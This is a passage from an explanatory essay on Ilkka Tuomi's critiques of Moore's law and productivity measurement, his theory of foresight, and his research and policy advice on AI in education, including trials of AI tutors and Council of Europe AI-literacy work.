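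The evidence is weaker for Kurzweil's further claim that the growth keeps speeding up. In a 2007 history of computing performance, the economist William Nordhaus found enormous gains but also a sharp break around the Second World War, which is hard to reconcile with one smooth curve. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI studied 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and found that calculating speed per dollar had doubled about every two and a half years, a 16-fold increase in a decade. This growth is still exponential, but much slower than the popular version of Moore's law. Chips for AI have gained more by using less precise arithmetic. By some industry estimates, the cost of a single transistor, which was Moore's subject in 1965, has hardly fallen since about 2012.

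### What the productivity figures measure

Faster chips don't by themselves make an economy more productive. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see computers everywhere except in the productivity statistics. By 2000 most economists thought computers' effect on productivity had appeared, at least in the United States. In *Economic productivity in the Knowledge Society*, a long review from 2004, Tuomi argued that their methods could not measure it.

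His main objection was again to the price indexes. If a manufacturer sells computers worth 100 million euros in each of two years, and statisticians judge that the second year's machines offer 25 per cent more for the money, they will record a 25 per cent rise in real output. Tuomi thought it circular to put technical progress into the figures and then conclude that technology had caused growth. He noted that without the adjustment, the chip and computer industries had grown rather slowly, because falling prices largely offset the rise in units sold.

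The charge of circularity goes too far. A better computer is worth more to its user, and statistics that ignored quality would count a PC from 2004 as equal to one from 1984. But Tuomi was right that the result depends heavily on which features the statisticians value and how much. This also weakens his own case against Moore's law, which relied partly on the same kind of index.

Tuomi also pointed out that the figures left out investment in intangibles such as knowledge. By one estimate, American firms were investing about $1 trillion a year in them, nearly as much as the $1.2 trillion of business investment that the accounts recorded for 2001. Computers also tend to benefit a firm only after it has changed how it works. Tweney's *Does Moore's Law still hold true?* quotes Tuomi as saying, "We often underestimate efforts and investments needed for organizational change".

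### Futures for which there are no data

Price indexes have particular trouble with new kinds of products. They can reflect a faster processor, but not the gain when people start to use computers for something they had never done before. Tuomi later based a view of forecasting on this kind of gap, in the article "Foresight in an unpredictable world" (2012) and in his 2018 chapter on ontological expansion, his term for the idea that reality keeps growing as evolution and innovation add things to it.

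The argument is that people can have data only about things that already exist, so data about the past cannot describe the new things that innovation creates. A telegraph company in 1870 could have counted its messages and projected their growth, but it had no figures for telephone calls. More data would have improved only its forecast of telegrams.

In his 2018 chapter, Tuomi named three principles behind this expansion. In a functional shift, something that served one purpose takes on another. Insect wings, for example, may have helped to collect heat before they were used for flight. Constant creation means novelty keeps appearing, an idea close to Bergson's. Relational ontology is the view that what a thing is depends on its relations to other things, so a computer becomes something different once it joins a network. Tuomi also suggested ways to model these processes with category theory,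 a branch of mathematics that describes objects through the relations between them.

In *Anticipation*, a set of webinar slides, Tuomi (2015) applied the argument to economics. Some economic models assume that people extend past trends and correct their errors. Others assume that people's expectations agree on average with the model's own predictions, and treat everything else as random shocks. He objected that neither kind of model has room for the surprises on which an innovative economy depends, and concluded that existing economic theory could not model a world in which innovation happens. This is too sweeping, because economists such as Paul Romer had been building models of growth through invention since around 1990. But those models do leave open what people will invent, which was Tuomi's real concern.

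He set out his alternative more fully in an article on chronotopes, models of time and space that shape which actions seem possible. The Russian physiologist Ukhtomsky introduced the term, and the literary scholar Mikhail Bakhtin made it well known. Tuomi (2019), in *Chronotopes of foresight*, compared three approaches:

- Probabilistic foresight estimates how likely events are, and treats the future as a repetition of the past.
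- Possibilistic foresight tells several stories about what might happen, as in the scenario method associated with the consultant Peter Schwartz. The stories can include innovations, but the method still describes the surrounding world through existing forces and trends.
- Constructivist foresight, which Tuomi proposed, brings people together in dialogue to create a future instead of trying to know it.

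Tuomi did not want to abolish the first two, and thought a good strategist should know when to use each. This is sensible, since a government planning its schools needs a forecast of the number of children. The constructivist approach, however, is hard to test. A forecast can turn out wrong, but when a group tries to create a future and something else happens, it is difficult to tell whether the method failed or the group was unlucky.

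Moore's law may describe a future that people created by planning for it. Mollick (2006) found that the law's actual performance did not justify the praise it received, but also described how companies turned its predictions into production goals, which helped to confirm it. In 2002 Tuomi had denied that the law drove the industry. By 2015 he was studying how models of the future direct development. If they do, even a forecast that fitted the data poorly could have helped engineers and investors agree on what to build next.

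## AI in education: arguments and present advisory work

In 2018, Tuomi wrote *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Learning, Teaching, and Education* for the JRC. Its main model comes from activity theory, a branch of psychology that grew out of Vygotsky's work, and divides what people do into activities, acts and operations. Educating children is an activity, which gets its purpose from society. Marking an essay is an act, with a definite goal inside that activity. Spotting a misspelt word is an operation, which an experienced teacher performs without thinking about it. A machine that takes over an operation makes the work faster, while one that alters the activity can change what people want from schools. Tuomi thought the neural networks of the time worked mostly at the level of operations.

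Tuomi advised policymakers to keep people involved in decisions, because AI systems might never be able to fully explain their own. He also warned that AI could spread bad teaching methods. This was a real risk because existing school practices are often the easiest to automate.

Tuomi returned to this problem with Wayne Holmes, an education researcher at University College London, in *State of the Art and Practice in AI in Education* (2022). They sorted AI systems by whether they served students, teachers or institutions. Many products for students promised personalized learning, but Holmes and Tuomi objected that these products varied only the route and pace, and led every student to the same prescribed content. They also found little independent evidence that the products worked at scale. OpenAI released ChatGPT late that year, so the paper describes the market just before students had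 general-purpose chatbots.

### What schools are for

In *Adding intelligence to AIED policy and practice*, his essay for UNESCO's 2025 anthology, Tuomi addressed why schools would still be needed if large language models become experts and knowledge becomes a commodity. He argued that compulsory education exists to form people who can take part competently in social, cultural and economic life, not to have them pass tests, so he thought it "quite irrelevant" whether an AI system could pass one. It also follows that getting pupils through a fixed curriculum faster doesn't prove a product's worth.

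Educators usually define competence as a mixture of knowledge, skills and attitudes. Tuomi wanted to replace this with agency, which he defines as a person's socially and technically supported ability to take part in the world and change it. Suppose pupils want the council to make a road crossing outside their school safer. They may use AI to find the accident figures and draft a letter, but they also have to win over their neighbours and decide what to ask for. A test of what they remember about local government would not measure most of this.

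Tuomi drew here on the educational theorist Gert Biesta, who distinguishes three purposes of education. Qualification gives people knowledge and skills, socialisation brings them into a community, and subjectification helps them become independent persons. Tuomi expected the last two to matter more as knowledge became easy to obtain. He held a similar view well before ChatGPT, and in 2015 he published a short article on a "capability-based" future for education. The word recalls the economist Amartya Sen, who judges social arrangements by what they enable people to do and be.

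One difficulty is that agency depends on content. A child who can't read fluently has little power to change anything, and schools know how to test reading. Tuomi did not deny this; he held only that education is more than mastering a curriculum. But he wanted researchers to measure the expansion of people's capabilities, and the essay gives no way to do so, which makes it little help to a ministry choosing between two reading programs.

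### The learner and the machine as a pair

Tuomi argued that ordinary automation takes a task away from a person, but an adaptive AI system becomes part of how a learner thinks. He concluded that researchers must study the person and the system together, because the software has no educational effect by itself. Its effect also depends on how teachers use it. One may use a tutoring program's reports to decide whom to help next, while another uses the program to keep a class quiet. Tuomi cited his 2004 review of productivity, which had made the same point about computers in firms.

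This brought him into conflict with the movement for evidence-based education, which began in the 1990s and wanted schools to stop spending money on the basis of hopes and intuitions. In 2002 the United States Department of Education set up the What Works Clearinghouse, which collects studies of teaching methods and ranks randomised controlled trials highest. In such a trial, researchers randomly assign pupils or whole classes to a method. Apart from the method, the groups should then differ only by chance, so the difference between their average results estimates the method's effect.

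Tuomi objected that an average can hide harm. If 60 of 100 pupils gain 15 points from a program and the other 40 lose 10, the average gain is 5 points and the program looks mildly useful. He also thought that randomisation removes the context a school needs to know about. Personalised AI adds a further problem because each learner gets something different. He compared this to medicine in which "the dosage, the content of the pill and the disease" all change from one patient to the next.

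He was just as critical of the existing studies. In a longer journal article, also from 2025, he accepted that research on AI in education suggests some benefits, but concluded that its flaws were too serious to base policy or practice on it. In the UNESCO essay, he cited a 2024 analysis by Melissa Bond and colleagues, who examined 66 earlier reviews and found that many relied on weak primary research.

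Tuomi preferred realist evaluation, a method that the sociologists Ray Pawson and Nick Tilley developed in the 1990s. Evaluators using it ask what works, for whom and in what context. They start with a proposed mechanism, for example that instant feedback helps pupils correct a mistake before it becomes a habit, and then look for the conditions in which it operates. Feedback might help a pupil who already grasps the method but discourage one who does not. Asking when feedback works is better than asking whether it works on average, but evaluators still need to separate its effect from everything else that happened in the classroom, and randomisation is a good way to do this.

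### Bloom's two sigma

Much of the hope for AI tutors goes back to a 1984 article by the American educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom. It described experiments in which two of his doctoral students compared three ways of teaching the same material. One group of pupils had ordinary lessons in a class of about 30. A second group had classes of the same size with mastery learning, in which pupils take regular tests and correct their mistakes before moving on. A third group had mastery learning with a personal tutor.

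Bloom measured the differences in standard deviations, a unit of how widely scores spread around their average, written with the Greek letter sigma. The average tutored pupil scored two standard deviations above the average of the ordinary class, higher than about 98 per cent of that class if scores follow a bell curve. Mastery learning in a group gave a gain of about one standard deviation, enough to reach the 84th percentile. Since no country could afford a tutor for every child, Bloom challenged researchers to find a group method that worked as well. Developers of tutoring software took his result as a measure of what a machine might achieve.

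Developers of educational AI promise to treat every learner differently, but they justify the promise with a number from studies that average over learners. Tuomi called this contradiction the "Bloomian paradox" in his longer article. He argued that standard deviations and randomised studies "make little sense" when the treatment varies from one student to another.

This goes too far. The standard deviation describes the spread of the pupils' scores, whether or not they all had the same lesson. A trial can also test the whole adaptive system by comparing pupils who use it with pupils who have ordinary teaching. Medical researchers test psychotherapy this way, although no two patients have the same conversation. Bloom's tutors presumably adapted to their pupils too. Such a trial also studies Tuomi's preferred unit of analysis, because it measures what happens when learners and software work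 together.

Greg Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues ran a trial of this kind at Harvard, published as *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025). They split 194 students in an introductory physics course into two groups. In one week, the first group worked at home with an AI tutor while the second attended a class built around discussion and problem-solving. The next week the groups swapped and studied a new topic. The tutor ran on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and the teachers gave it worked solutions so that it would not make up its own.

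Students started with a median test score of 2.75 points. Those who had the class reached 3.5 and those who had the tutor reached 4.5, so the tutor more than doubled the gain. The tutor group also spent less time, a median of 49 minutes compared with an hour in class. The table lists the result alongside Bloom's and a 2011 review by the computer scientist Kurt VanLehn, who found that human tutors were much less effective than Bloom had reported and that good tutoring software nearly matched them.

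| Comparison | Difference in standard deviations | Rank of the average tutored student in the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom: human tutor against ordinary class | 2.0 | 98th percentile |
| VanLehn: human tutor against no tutor | 0.79 | 79th percentile |
| VanLehn: software that checks each step against no tutor | 0.76 | 78th percentile |
| Kestin and colleagues: AI tutor against active class | 0.73 to 1.3 | 77th to 90th percentile |

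The figures are not strictly comparable, because a well-run active class is a higher baseline than no tutoring. VanLehn also pointed out that Bloom's tutored pupils had to reach a higher standard than the others before moving on, which probably explains part of the two-sigma effect.

The Harvard trial shows that researchers can usefully randomise a personalised treatment. It does not resolve Tuomi's worry about context, because it covered two lessons for selected undergraduates and tested the students soon afterwards. A headteacher in Helsinki could not infer much from it about a year of mathematics for 13-year-olds. Frequent model changes also strengthen Tuomi's case. Companies replace their models every few months, so the system schools can buy has usually changed by the time a trial is published.

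Trials can also answer some of Tuomi's questions about context. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish secondary school to practise mathematics in one of three ways: without AI, with a plain chatbot, or with a chatbot that gave hints designed by teachers. In practice sessions, the plain-chatbot group did 48 per cent better than the group without AI, and the group with hints did 127 per cent better. In a later exam without AI, the plain-chatbot group scored 17 per cent lower than pupils who had never had AI, while the group with hints did about as well as those pupils. Both chatbots used the same underlying model, so the harm depended on how the pupils and the software worked together, as Tuomi would expect, but a randomised trial was needed to show this.

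The European Commission has since reached a similar conclusion from a wider body of research. Its *Friend or foe?* (2026) reports that students learn more when they engage constructively with generative AI and less when they accept its answers without question. The Commission's *New reports examine how AI and digital technologies are shaping education* (2026) adds that educational tools generally produce better results than general-purpose ones, and that better performance with AI does not necessarily mean better learning.

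That last distinction is awkward for Tuomi, because if a person's abilities include the tools that support them, it is unclear why an exam should take the tools away. The Turkish pupils with the plain chatbot could solve more problems while they had it, so on a strict reading of his definition their agency had grown. He could reply that they had become dependent on a service they neither controlled nor understood. That is sensible, but it brings back the old idea that some knowledge has to be in the pupil's own head.

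### An actor without intentions

Tuomi's view of AI has changed since 2018, when he saw it mainly as a way to automate routine operations. He now calls it a new kind of technology because it interacts with human thinking, communication and development. In the UNESCO essay, he wrote that AI systems have no intentions of their own but do have "agentic powers", since they can make choices and change material, cognitive and social realities. For example, a program that ranks applicants for a university course has no intentions, but its ranking affects who is admitted.

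He gave no argument for the first half of this view, which philosophers dispute. Daniel Dennett held that a system has intentions if people can reliably predict its behaviour by assuming that it does. By that standard, an AI agent that plans and works for hours towards a goal may well have intentions. Tuomi's practical point does not depend on this, because the applicant loses the place whether or not the program intended it.

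He also complained that regulation of AI in education concentrates on restricting uses and preventing harm. In the terms of political philosophy, it protects negative freedom, or freedom from interference by others. Education also needs positive freedom, the real ability to do and become something. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 illustrates his complaint. It imposes strict requirements on software that grades students or decides admissions, and it bans most systems that infer students' emotions, which protects students but does not teach them anything.

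Part of this imbalance arises because a law can ban cameras more easily than it can widen what pupils can do, which takes trained teachers, time and money. Protection also supports agency to some extent, since children who know that a system records every mistake may stop experimenting. Tuomi does not oppose regulation as such. The reading list in the Council of Europe's *AI literacy for human rights, democracy and social agency* includes a paper he wrote for the organisation in 2024 on a general approach to regulating AI in education.

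### Work for the Council of Europe

According to a 2025 UNESCO author note, Tuomi was developing two texts for the Council of Europe, a recommendation on AI literacy and a policy toolbox on AI in education. The Council of Europe is a 46-state organisation, separate from the European Union, that works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

The recommendation is now finished. The organisation's Committee of Ministers adopted it in Monaco in the first week of September 2026, as the Council of Europe announced on 4 September. Recommendations of this kind do not bind governments, although this one asks them to review what they have done within five years. The Council of Europe's *Artificial Intelligence Literacy for Democratic Societies* (2026) summarises its model, which has three dimensions:

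- The human dimension, which has priority, covers what AI does to people, their rights and their societies.
- The technological dimension covers how AI systems work, including their dependence on data and their limits.
- The practical dimension covers using AI safely and effectively in real situations.

Tuomi was one of several people behind this text. Wayne Holmes, his co-author from 2022, had written the *Discussion paper on Draft Recommendation on AI literacy* (2025) on his own. Tuomi joined Holmes and two other consultants, Jen Persson and Ron Salaj, in writing *Guidelines for developing and promoting the human dimension for AI literacy*, which sets out 18 principles. The guidelines treat AI literacy as the development of social agency, so that people can shape technical change instead of passively adapting to it. This is very close to Tuomi's own position, though the document does not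 identify who wrote which part.

The ministers kept much of this. They sorted their 22 principles into four groups, one of which has social agency in its title, and they want citizens to be able to refuse AI as well as use it. Some of the consultants' more political topics, such as the geopolitics of AI and its use in weapons, have no separate principle in the Council of Europe's official summary. Another principle in the summary describes AI as a tool that lacks real agency, whereas Tuomi's essay had called AI an actor and more than an instrument. The ministers were mainly warning people not to mistake software for a human being, and Tuomi would agree. But a pupil who learns that AI is only a tool may overlook the influence that worried him.

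The toolbox has taken longer. It is meant to help ministries, schools and other bodies turn general principles into decisions about AI. Its draft had three parts, on governance, education and AI literacy. According to the programme in the Council of Europe's *Artificial Intelligence and Education* (2025), Tuomi and Salaj were to introduce the toolbox at a conference in Strasbourg in October 2025, where participants would comment on the draft. Tuomi was also scheduled to chair a policymakers' discussion of the literacy recommendation.

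The Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Committee of Experts on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) set a deadline of 31 March 2026 for the toolbox. According to the Council of Europe's *Abridged report of the 9th plenary meeting* (2026), the organisation's education committee approved a revised work plan for the experts in March 2026, with final outputs due in November 2027. The report gives no separate date for the toolbox, which still seems to be in preparation as of December 2026.

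### Advice to the European Union and UNESCO

Tuomi was also senior thematic expert for the European Commission group that wrote ethical guidelines for teachers on AI and data, first published in 2022. The guidelines contain more questions for schools than rules, such as whether teachers can override a system and whether pupils know they are dealing with one. The Commission released an updated edition on 5 March 2026, according to *Shaping education*, a report from SwissCore, Switzerland's research and education office in Brussels. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the ethical use of artificial intelligence* (2026) group their examples by whether AI supports teachers, students or schools, much as Holmes and Tuomi did. Tuomi's author note predates this edition, so it is evidence only of his part in the first.

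Tuomi served as an expert on two AI competence frameworks that UNESCO published in 2024. The teachers' framework lists 15 competences and the students' 12, and both cover a human-centred attitude to AI before technical skills. They fit his views only partly, because he had wanted to redefine competence as agency, and frameworks of this kind divide it into items that a ministry can put in a syllabus. In the students' framework, though, the most advanced learners are also expected to help design AI systems, which is closer to changing the world than to mastering content.

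Tuomi also returned to science for policy, the field he had worked in at Seville. Between 2024 and 2025 he took part in a European Union exercise in which countries compared how they connect researchers with policymakers. He wrote its report on sharing knowledge and its final report. In the UNESCO essay, he argued that publishing good evidence is not enough, because knowledge about what worked in one place is hard to apply elsewhere. He thinks officials must learn to interpret it for their own circumstances, alongside conflicting evidence and other people's views of the problem.

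He based this on the American philosopher John Dewey, who held that people learn when a routine breaks down and they have to form and test a new idea. Tuomi wanted governments to learn in the same way, by treating policies as experiments that change how officials understand a problem. For example, a ministry might let a few dozen schools use an AI tutor in different ways, watch what teachers and pupils do with it, and revise the aims of the scheme as well as the software. This approach would suit a technology that changes quickly, but it would require officials to admit early mistakes in public and to keep the same people on the problem long enough to learn from those mistakes.
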